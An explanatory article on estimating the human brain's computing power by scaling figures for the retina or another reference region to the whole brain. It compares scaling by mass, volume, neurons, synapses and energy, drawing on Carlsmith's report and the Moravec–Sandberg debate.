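# Scaling regional compute estimates to the whole brain by volume, mass, neurons or synapses

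## What does it mean to scale a regional estimate to the whole brain?

An estimate of the brain's computing power describes how fast a computer would have to run to do what a human brain does. One way to make such an estimate is to take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, find how much computing the machine needs for it, and multiply up to the whole brain. The multiplier depends on the measure used, because the ratio of the brain's mass to the part's mass may be quite different from the ratio of their cell counts. For estimates that start from the retina, the choice of measure can change the result by a factor of a thousand.

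### Cells, regions and operations

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Its branches, called dendrites, collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries its own signal away. This signal is a spike, a brief jump in the voltage across the cell's membrane that happens when the voltage passes a threshold. A synapse is where the end of an axon meets another neuron. A spike that arrives there can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Carlsmith's survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), uses round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds.

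The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results down the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million axons. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain and is involved in sensation, movement, thought and emotion. Signals from the retina pass through a relay deeper in the brain and first reach the cortex at the primary visual cortex, or V1, where neurons respond to features such as lines and edges at particular angles. The cerebellum sits under the back of the cortex and takes up a tenth of the brain's volume but holds about 80% of its neurons. It is best known for coordinating movement and learning new movements, but the 2024 review *Cerebellar Functions Beyond Movement and Learning* also lists memory, language, mood and sleep among its functions.

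Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation. Carlsmith puts a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, at 4 × 10¹⁷. Older work uses "calculations" or "instructions" per second, often in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which convert only roughly to FLOP/s.

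The question is how many floating-point operations a computer would need to produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. The brain itself need not do floating-point arithmetic. The question is narrow because Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

### The functional method and the forecasts behind it

Most estimates in the literature multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes arrive and by a budgeted number of operations per spike. Carlsmith calls this the *mechanistic method*. It requires deciding which biological details matter, and neuroscientists disagree about that. The *functional method* avoids this decision, at least for one region. If a program already does that region's job, the compute it uses is enough for the job, however the cells do it. This region is the *reference region*,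 and the estimate for the rest of the brain is extrapolated from it.

People estimated the computing power of the whole brain mainly to predict when computers would match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had noticed that AI programs' abilities tended to track the speed of the machines researchers could afford. So in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) scaled up an estimate for the retina to the whole brain, then extrapolated the long fall in the price of computing to predict when that much computing power would be affordable. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and expected suitable computers in the 2020s. In an earlier forecast of this kind, which he later described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he had predicted that a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough by about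 2020 or 2030.

The standard objection is that hardware is not enough, because somebody must also write or train the software. Training takes far more computation than running. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which drew on Carlsmith's work, therefore used the brain figure as one input to an estimate of the computation needed to *train* a system with human-level abilities, and forecast such a system around the 2050s. That date now looks about twenty years too late. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mostly to a separate input, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the compute requirement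 was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

Estimates of the brain's compute are also used for purposes unrelated to dates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's preferred 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a benchmark for how many digital minds a given stock of hardware might support. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) sets 10¹⁶ as a unit for measuring a civilisation's computing, though it says the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". Both figures are based more on counts of synapses and spikes than on any one region. Carlsmith also gives functional estimates less weight, using them mainly to check whether the mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is badly off.

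### The formula

The arithmetic fits on one line:

whole-brain compute = regional compute × (brain's units ÷ region's units)

The "units" can be grams, cubic centimetres, neurons, synapses or watts. The fraction in brackets is the *scaling factor*. If the brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the region, the scaling factor by neurons is 1,000.

Moving the brackets makes the assumption easier to see:

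whole-brain compute = (regional compute ÷ region's units) × brain's units

The term in brackets is now the *compute per unit*, the number of operations per second that each neuron or gram of the reference region accounts for. The formula applies the same figure to every neuron or gram in the brain.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, published a calculation of this form in 2005, which Carlsmith reports. A simulation at the University of Texas had reproduced the function of a patch of cerebellum with 10,000 neurons, using about 100 million calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied this by 100 billion neurons and got 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain. His calculation applies the cerebellar figure to every neuron, including those in the cortex and the brainstem.

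Scaling can give the right total even if compute per unit varies between regions. The brain's true requirement is the sum, over all its regions, of each region's compute per unit times its number of units. The scaled figure is therefore correct whenever the reference region's compute per unit equals the brain-wide average. In practice, finding that average would require compute figures for the other regions, and those could be added up directly without any scaling.

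### Two units, two answers

Suppose a brain has only two regions. Region A weighs 10 grams and region B weighs 90 grams, but each has 1 billion neurons. A machine can do A's job with 100 operations per second, and nobody has worked out how many B's job would take.

| Unit | Region A | Region B | Whole brain | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 | 200 operations per second |
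| Mass | 10 g | 90 g | 100 g | 10 | 1,000 operations per second |

The two estimates differ by a factor of five even though every measurement in the table is exact. They differ only in their figure for region B, which neither method bases on any knowledge of what B does. Scaling by neurons gives B 100 operations per second, because B has as many neurons as A. Scaling by mass gives it 900, because B is nine times as heavy as A.

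The factor of five arises because region A has 100 million neurons per gram, while the brain as a whole averages 20 million. In general, the ratio of an estimate by mass to an estimate by neurons equals the ratio of the region's neuron density to the brain's. The same holds for any other pair of units, so two estimates agree only if the region contains both units in the same proportion as the whole brain does.

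The choice of reference region matters as much as the choice of unit. Suppose B is later found to need 300 operations per second. Scaling from B by neurons gives 600 and by mass gives about 333, so mass now gives the lower answer instead of the higher one. The true total is 400, which none of the four scaled estimates matches.

Agreement between units also doesn't show that an estimate is correct. If region B had 9 billion neurons instead of 1 billion, both scaling factors would be ten and both estimates would be 1,000. The agreement would show only that A and B have the same neuron density, and B could still need 50 or 50,000 operations per second.

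### Where the errors come in

Errors can come from the region's compute figure, from the measurements of volume, mass, neurons or synapses, and from the assumption that compute per unit is the same across the brain. These errors multiply because the formula multiplies the regional figure by a scaling factor. If the regional figure is ten times too high and the scaling factor is two times too high, the whole-brain estimate is twenty times too high.

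It is hard to know whether the machine used for a regional estimate really does the region's job. Carlsmith tries an estimate from EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories and would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second, roughly the human rate. The visual cortex does something like this, but it also does much else. In mice, the animal's own movements predict activity in V1, and V1 can fill in missing parts of a moving image. Carlsmith therefore needs a value for the share of the visual cortex that the network matches. He tries values from 0.3% to 10%, describes them as very made-up, and doubts that the question has a clear meaning, comparing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. An error in the regional figure would remain even if every neuron in the brain had the same requirements.

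The measured amounts are less certain than their wide use suggests. The usual figure in textbooks and papers is 86 billion neurons in the human brain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that number to four male brains, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 73 to 99 billion for the average. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women, and those data put the average between 61 and 73 billion. This uncertainty is tolerable for scaling, because replacing the lowest of these values with the highest changes the result by less than a factor of two.

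Figures for single regions can be even less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the cerebral cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Published weights for the human retina range from 0.02 to 0.4 grams, and because scaling by mass divides by the region's weight, this twentyfold difference changes the whole-brain estimate twentyfold. Synapses are harder to count than cells. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) warns that reliable totals for whole brains are difficult to obtain, and it found none even for the larval zebrafish. These are ordinary measurement problems, though, and studying more brains with better microscopes should reduce them.

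More accurate counts would not justify the assumption of equal compute per unit. Compute per unit depends on the program as well as the tissue, so it can't be determined by examining cells alone. Moravec's estimate implies 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He conceded that this is probably too little to simulate an actual neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. The figure was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Each neuron's 1,000 instructions are its share of the group's work, after the programmer has found whatever shortcuts the group's task allows. Edge detection may allow much better shortcuts than planning does. If so, two regions doing these tasks would have different compute per neuron even if they had the same number of identical cells.

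### Enough, not the least possible

Even a functional estimate with no errors would show only that a certain amount of compute is enough to match a brain, and a smaller amount might also be enough. Carlsmith compares this to planning a brick bridge over a river where the only existing bridge is steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, the builder might conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. A better design might need far fewer, and studying the steel bridge does not reveal how many fewer. Similarly, a program that does the retina's work shows that a certain amount of compute is enough for the retina, but a later program may do the same work with less. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers Carlsmith consulted, expected the gap between the sufficient amount and the minimum to be small for at least some tasks, those where the brain's methods are nearly as efficient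 as possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

The scaling assumption is also easier to meet if the estimate only has to be sufficient. The reference region's compute needs per unit then have to be at least as high as the brain-wide average, but don't have to match it. In the invented brain, 200 operations per second are enough if B's neurons need no more than A's, and more than enough if they need less. If B's neurons need more, 200 is too few, even though 100 was enough for region A.

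## How much do results from the retina differ by scaling factor?

The retina suits the functional method because researchers know what it does, and its signals travel almost entirely one way, towards the brain. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, calls the retina probably the best understood part of the brain. Artificial retinas still work badly, but Meister attributes this to the difficulty of connecting a device to the right fibres of the optic nerve, and thinks computing the signals would be manageable.

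Although the retina is well understood, estimates based on it range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second for the whole brain. One V100 chip could supply a hundred times the lowest figure, while the highest would take 250 Fugaku supercomputers.

### Moravec's billion calculations per second

Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the retina, pass signals through layers of intermediate neurons to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the image. Many fire faster when light falls on the centre of their patch and slower when it falls on the surrounding ring, while others do the reverse. Ganglion cells therefore respond little to uniform light and strongly to edges. They also respond most strongly when the light changes, so a moving object activates the cells along its outline.

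Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, treated the retina's output as a million edge or motion detections, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video image. Multiplying these gives the figure for the whole retina:

1,000,000 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

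The figure of ten per second comes from human perception, since people stop seeing separate images at about that rate. Moravec acknowledged that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, and using 50 would make the final estimate five times higher. The figure of 100 instructions seems more reliable, because Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought Moravec's estimates of the computing needed for robot vision were probably accurate.

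A bigger worry is that Moravec's estimate leaves out several things the retina does besides detecting edges and motion. When an object moves, the wave of activity among the ganglion cells keeps pace with its true position or even its leading edge, although the photoreceptors take time to respond. If a regular series of flashes skips one, some cells fire when the missing flash was due. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and it reduces its output while the eye jumps.

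### Two networks that predict spikes

Newer models predict the retina's actual output, the spikes of its ganglion cells. Researchers show images to a retina in a dish, record the spikes, and train a neural network to predict them from the images. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) did this with salamander cells and natural scenes. Their network's predictions correlated with the real responses at more than 0.7. That is close to the ceiling, because a cell's responses to repeated showings of the same scene correlate at only about 0.8. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells and a network that carries information forward from one moment to the next. It captured about 80% of the variation a model could in principle explain.

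Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who worked on the salamander network, supplied a count of its operations for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). The network's input is a square of 50 × 50 pixels over 40 successive 10-millisecond time steps. For each prediction, the first layer does 187 million operations and the second does 10.5 million. The last layer, which turns the result into a firing rate for one ganglion cell, does 10,816. At 100 predictions a second, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

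Nearly all of that work can serve many cells at once. Another ganglion cell needs its own last layer, which costs about a million FLOP/s, and can share everything before it. The cost per cell therefore depends almost entirely on how many cells share a network:

| Ganglion cells per network | FLOP/s for the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
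| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 676 | 2.04 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 2,500 | 2.24 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁶ | 9 × 10¹² |

Experiments typically involve 5 to 15 cells. Baccus could easily imagine 676 or 2,500, but these numbers come from the 26 × 26 positions in the network's second layer and the 50 × 50 pixels in its input, not from a count of the ganglion cells that cover a patch of that size in a human eye. Carlsmith uses 2,500, rounds the compute to 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, and gets 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina, but admits to having no clear idea how to choose the number. His estimate is equivalent to covering the retina with 400 copies of the network.

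Carlsmith counted the primate network's operations himself, and nobody on Batty's team confirmed the count. The network does about 106,000 operations per step and takes 1,200 steps a second, or roughly 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how to divide this among cells, so he assigned all of it to one cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The tenfold gap between the two networks comes mostly from how Carlsmith assigns compute to cells. He divides the salamander network's compute among 2,500 cells but doesn't divide the primate network's. If he had assigned each network's compute to a single cell, the salamander estimate would have been about 200 times the primate one, instead of a tenth of it.

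Either figure could be too low for a human retina. Both networks take small black-and-white images and were trained on a narrow range of scenes. Baccus's laboratory had barely tested dim light or sudden changes in brightness. It had also not checked whether the network reproduces the way different cells fire together, which most researchers think carries information. A model can also make serious mistakes despite a high correlation. Baccus gives the example of a model that misses a tiger in the bushes, which might lower its score very little.

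There are better reasons to think the figures are too high. At ten images a second, the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about half the FLOP/s of the salamander network. Yet classifiers of this general type commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which contain about 60 times as many numbers as a 50 × 50 square, and they detect edges on the way to recognising objects. Carlsmith also points out that nobody has yet shown that predicting the spikes requires networks this large. Baccus and Meister both expect a model of the whole retina to need at most about one simple unit per cell.

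Carlsmith also mentions an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar but leaves it out of the main comparison. Sarpeshkar assumes that each synapse in the retina needs one multiplication 12 times a second, which gives a total of at least 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. That is ten times Moravec's figure and a thousandth of the figure for the network that needs less compute. Sarpeshkar gives little justification for the assumption, so the estimate can't settle which figure is right, but it shows how large the gap is between Moravec's figure and the networks'.

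### From the retina to the brain

Carlsmith multiplies each of the three starting figures by scaling factors for five units. Moravec's column is in calculations per second, and the other two are in FLOP/s.

| Unit | Scaling factor | From Moravec's 10⁹ | From Maheswaranathan's 10¹³ | From Batty's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
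| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| All units | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |

The results in Moravec's column overlap Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but most of the results from the networks lie above it. Carlsmith treats those as only weak evidence that the brain needs more, partly because the networks may use more compute than necessary and partly because nobody knows what running them across a whole retina would involve. He also finds it a little surprising that the tasks Moravec left out would multiply the retina's compute requirement by 10,000 or 100,000.

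The endnotes that Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's report contain the inputs to each factor. Before rounding, they work out as follows:

| Unit | Whole brain | Retina | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,500 g | 0.02 g (Moravec) or 0.4 g (Sarpeshkar) | 75,000 or 3,750 |
| Volume | 1,500 or 1,400 cm³ | 0.015 cm³ (implied by Moravec's ratio) or 0.4 cm³ (Sarpeshkar) | 100,000 or 3,500 |
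| Neurons | 100 billion | 100 million with photoreceptors, about 10 million without | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ | 1 billion | 100,000 or 1,000,000 |
| Energy use | 14.6 watts | 3.4 milliwatts | 4,300 |

Four of the five units have a tenfold range or more. The ranges for mass and volume are wide because two authors disagree about the size of the retina. The range for neurons is wide because people can reasonably disagree about which cells to count. The range for synapses comes entirely from differing estimates of the brain's total, since Carlsmith uses only one figure for the retina.

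### How much does a retina weigh?

The two weights differ by a factor of 20, but the scaling factors differ by a factor of 25 because of rounding. Readers can check the weights by multiplying the retina's area by its thickness and by the density of nerve tissue, which is about one gram per cubic centimetre.

BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists the area of the human retina as 1,094 mm². This figure is a calculation that treats the eye as a sphere 22 mm across, with an inner surface of about 1,520 mm², and assumes that the retina covers 72% of that surface. Direct measurements are somewhat higher. In *Determination of retinal surface area*, Nagra, Gilmartin and colleagues scanned the eyes of 73 adults with magnetic resonance imaging and found an average of 1,363 mm². Their volunteers were short-sighted on average, and short-sighted eyes are longer and have larger retinas.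 An earlier group dissected donated eyes and found an average of 1,204 mm², although dissected tissue can shrink. The average area of a normal retina is therefore probably between 1,050 and 1,400 mm².

Sarpeshkar's figure of 0.4 grams is based on an area of 2,500 mm², which is too large for one retina. Nagra and colleagues found that the entire inner surface of the eyeball averages 2,058 mm², including the parts with no retina. The 2,500 mm² may be for both eyes, since it is close to the area of two retinas. If so, it shouldn't be used here, because all three compute figures are for a single retina with a million ganglion cells.

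Moravec underestimates the size of the retina. He describes it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes its area less than a tenth of the real one. His thickness is too large, as BioNumbers gives a range of 0.08 to 0.32 mm, so the two errors partly cancel. A retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick would have a volume of 0.05 cm³, and the brain would be 30,000 times as large. His ratio of 100,000 requires a retina of 0.015 cm³.

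Thickness provides another test of the two weights. A retina with an area of 1,094 mm² and a weight of 0.02 grams would average 18 micrometres thick, less than a quarter of the retina's thickness at its thinnest point. At 0.4 grams, it would average 366 micrometres, which is more than the listed maximum. With the larger area from the scans, a 0.4-gram retina would still average 293 micrometres. *Swept-source optical coherence tomography imaging of macular retinal and choroidal structures* reports a mean of 283 micrometres in 146 healthy eyes, but only for the macula, the small central area that people use for detailed vision. The macula is 4 mm in diameter according to BioNumbers, which is about 1% of the retina's area.

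The best available correction is to keep Sarpeshkar's average thickness of 160 micrometres but replace his figure for the retina's area. A retina of 1,094 mm² then weighs about 0.18 grams, and one of 1,363 mm² weighs about 0.22 grams. Moravec's estimate of the weight is therefore too low by a factor of around ten, and Sarpeshkar's is too high by a factor of about two. Dividing the brain's 1,500 grams by the corrected weights gives a scaling factor between 7,000 and 9,000.

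The average thickness is now the least certain input. The factor would be about 17,000 if the whole retina were as thin as its thinnest part, and about 4,300 if it were as thick as its thickest part. The true average must lie between these extremes, so for a given area the factor is uncertain by at most fourfold.

For his forecast, Moravec multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS for the brain. With the corrected weight, the same method gives 7 to 9 million MIPS, or less than 10¹³ calculations per second. Moravec had reasons for scaling by size instead of cell counts, chiefly that the retina packs unusually small neurons close together, but those reasons apply whether or not his figure for size was right.

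### Which cells count?

Counts of the retina's cells agree much better than its published weights do. The review *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* gives about 100 million photoreceptors, 95% of them rods and the rest cones. Baccus uses the same numbers and adds roughly 10 million other cells. One entry in BioNumbers gives 110 to 125 million rods. Another gives a billion, which is about ten times as many as the other sources and probably a mistake.

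The retina has about 110 million neurons if every signalling cell is included, so the brain, with 100 billion, has about 900 times as many. Without the photoreceptors, the ratio is 10,000. More careful counting would barely change either ratio. The tenfold difference depends on whether a cell that mainly detects light should count the same as a cell that processes signals.

A scaling calculation should count the units that do the job the machine has matched, although biologists class all photoreceptors as neurons, which favours the lower ratio. Baccus suggested to Carlsmith that in bright light it might make more sense to count the cones but not the rods. That leaves about 15 million cells and a scaling factor of roughly 6,700. This seems the fairer choice for the salamander network, since nobody has shown that it can handle dim light. Including 95 million rods would spread its compute over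 cells whose main job it may not do.

Moravec's estimate for the whole brain would have been 100 times lower if he had scaled by neurons instead of volume. In his estimate, the retina has 100 million neurons and needs 10⁹ calculations per second, or ten per neuron. Scaling by volume gave him a total that implies 1,000 per neuron for the brain. At ten per neuron, the brain would need 10¹² calculations per second.

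Much of that hundredfold difference came from an incorrect weight for the retina. With the corrected weight and all the photoreceptors included, the retina has about 500 to 600 million neurons per gram and the brain about 67 million. Scaling by mass therefore gives an estimate eight or nine times as high as scaling by neurons. A better measurement of the retina would not remove this smaller gap, because it is a real difference between the units. If photoreceptors are left out, scaling by neurons gives a slightly higher estimate than scaling by mass.

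### Synapses and energy

Scaling by synapses gives by far the highest factors. A billion synapses across the retina's 100 million neurons is ten per neuron, while the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses come to between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron. An estimate scaled by synapses is therefore 100 to 1,000 times as high as one scaled by neurons, if all the photoreceptors are counted as neurons. The figure of a billion retinal synapses comes from Sarpeshkar, and Carlsmith could not tell where Sarpeshkar got it.

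Energy use has a single factor in the table only because Carlsmith relies on a single estimate. Sarpeshkar averaged two figures for the retina's power, 2.6 and 4.2 milliwatts, to get 3.4. Using them separately would give factors of about 5,600 and 3,500. The 4.2-milliwatt figure depends on the 0.4-gram retina, since Sarpeshkar multiplied a rate of energy use per gram by half that weight and then doubled the result. A lower weight would reduce this power estimate and raise the scaling factor towards the corrected factor for mass.

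### Dividing up the range

The lowest whole-brain figure, 10¹², combines Moravec's starting figure with the smallest scaling factor. The highest, 10²⁰, combines the primate network's figure with the largest. Between them lie eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, which divide neatly:

| Source of the difference | Lowest | Highest | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure for the retina | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 5 |
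| Scaling factor | 10³ | 10⁶ | 3 |
| Whole-brain result | 10¹² | 10²⁰ | 8 |

Disagreement about the retina's compute makes the whole-brain estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, while disagreement about which unit to scale by, and its value, makes them differ by a factor of 1,000.

This makes the starting figure look like the greater problem, but four of its five orders of magnitude lie between Moravec's estimate and the lower network estimate, which are for different tasks. Moravec estimated the compute needed to extract edges and motion from an image. The networks reproduce the spikes of individual cells, including any detail that the rest of the brain may ignore. Someone building a machine that sees well enough to get around could start from Moravec's figure, but an implant that sends signals down the optic nerve needs something closer to the networks' output.

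Among estimates that assume the retina does the same job, the scaling factor is the larger source of disagreement. Estimates from Moravec's figure alone span three orders of magnitude, all due to scaling. Estimates from the two networks span four, and scaling accounts for three of them. The remaining order of magnitude depends on how Carlsmith divided the networks' compute among cells, so it could easily have been larger. Assigning all of the salamander network's compute to one cell would raise the top of the range from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²².

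Correcting the retina's weight removes most of the spread in the mass and volume factors but doesn't narrow the overall range, because those factors fall between the extremes. The lowest factor comes from counting every photoreceptor as a neuron, and the highest comes from assuming 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain. Leaving out the photoreceptors and assuming 10¹⁴ synapses would cut the thousandfold range to about 25-fold, from 4,000 for energy to 100,000 for synapses.

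Synapses are also the only unit whose scaling factor is now clearly different from the rest. The corrected factor for mass and volume is 7,000 to 9,000, energy gives about 4,000, and neurons give 1,000 to 10,000, depending on whether photoreceptors are counted. Without synapses, scaling Moravec's starting figure gives 10¹² to 10¹³ calculations per second for the whole brain, and scaling the network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

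## Should tissue volume or neuron count be the measure?

Moravec kept his retina figure of 10⁹ calculations per second but changed the factor he used to scale it to the whole brain. In the 1980s he used a compromise between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes. By 1998 he was using volume alone, which made his estimate for the brain ten times higher. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, objected that Moravec should have used neuron count.

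### Three scaling factors

According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec made his earliest estimate in the early 1970s by comparing the brain's switching operations with those in computer circuits. This method, which didn't involve the retina, gave roughly 10¹² operations per second.

Moravec introduced the retina comparison in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) wrote that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. He multiplied by a "compromise factor" of 10,000 to get 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. He didn't explain the choice, but 10,000 is the geometric mean of the two ratios. In 1998 he multiplied by the volume ratio of 100,000 instead.

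| Basis | Scaling factor | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alone | 1,000 | 10¹² (1 trillion) |
| Compromise (1989) | 10,000 | 10¹³ (10 trillion) |
| Volume (1998) | 100,000 | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) |

Moravec remembered this differently in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), where he wrote that he had got 10 trillion by neuron count and then switched to volume. But neuron count alone would have given 1 trillion, and the 1989 text shows where the other factor of ten came from.

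One formula covers all three rows. Suppose that the computing a neuron does grows with its size, raised to some power *p*:

scaling factor = ratio of neurons × (ratio of tissue per neuron)^*p*

By Moravec's figures, the brain has 100 times as much tissue per neuron as the retina. If *p* is 0, a neuron's size doesn't affect how much computing it does, and the factor is 1,000. If *p* is 1, a neuron twice as large does twice the computing, and the factor is 100,000. His compromise corresponds to *p* = 1/2. The choice between volume and neuron count therefore depends on how much more computing a larger neuron does.

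Moravec offered two checks on the higher figure in his 1998 paper, but both are weak. One used Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Moravec rated its specialised chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his 100 million MIPS for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Scaling by neurons would give the brain only 1 million MIPS, less than Deep Blue, but this is weak evidence against using neuron count. Deep Blue won by examining enormous numbers of positions, while a human player examines very few, so the machine's speed is a poor guide to how much computing Kasparov needed. Moravec also had no independent measurement of the efficiency. His 1989 figure would have required an efficiency of three tenths, which he could also have called plausible.

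The other check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have tended to have about one megabyte for each MIPS, so this matches the estimate of 100 million MIPS. But Moravec attributed that ratio to customers, who find machines with too much memory for their speed unpleasantly slow, and there is no obvious reason for neurons to follow it.

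### Sandberg's objection and Moravec's reply

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), published in the same journal as the 1998 paper, contains comments by Sandberg and others, with Moravec's replies. Sandberg doubted that the retina was a good guide to the brain. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive and has to be flat to work, while the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. He thought these differences in structure and constraints ruled out comparing volumes. He preferred to compare neuron counts, and estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which has 100 million.

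Sandberg then mistakenly concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. His own factors give 1 to 10 million MIPS, so Moravec's figure would be too large by that amount. The upper factor also assumes a trillion neurons, more than ten times the modern count.

A separate estimate in the same comment was higher than Moravec's. Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, the cortex would need 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. The estimate is mechanistic, so it doesn't help decide how to scale up from the retina.

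Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing machine equivalent. But he thought volume was a far better basis than neuron count. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice as large, because both options take the same energy and materials. He therefore expected brain structures to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of neuron count.

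For example, Moravec suggested that one neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. Those 50 neurons have only 2,500 synapses in total, and it would take 200 of them to match the large neuron's 10,000. Either Moravec made a mistake too, or he thought a synapse on a small neuron could be worth four on a large one.

Moravec also rejected Sandberg's method of counting spikes, although he had counted switching operations himself in the 1970s. He argued that how much useful computation a given amount of switching produces depends heavily on how the components are arranged. In an essay on the website Edge, he made an argument that fits neuron count better than volume, writing that all the brain's neurons seem to work about as diligently as those in the visual system. If so, each neuron should get the same compute, yet the essay's estimate is still 100 trillion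 calculations per second.

Even if Moravec was right about resource demands, his conclusion doesn't quite follow. Evolution might have maximised the computation in every cubic millimetre and still produced more in some regions than in others, because regions do different jobs under different constraints. This is close to Sandberg's objection, and Moravec's argument about large and small neurons doesn't address it. His claim about resource demands is easier to test.

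### Do two small neurons cost the same as one large one?

Researchers can count a brain's neurons by breaking up the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, staining the nuclei that belong to neurons, and counting a sample. *All brains are made of this* (Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2014) used counts of this kind for the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest of the brain in each of 27 mammal species. The counts also covered glia, the cells that support, supply and insulate neurons.

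A neuron is hard to weigh with all its branches, so Mota and Herculano-Houzel estimated cell mass by fitting a model to how the densities of neurons and glia vary together. In their results, the average mass of a neuron varies more than 500-fold between structures and species, or 29-fold without the cerebellum, while the average mass of a glial cell varies only twofold. Neurons typically make up 60% to 80% of the tissue's mass, whatever their size.

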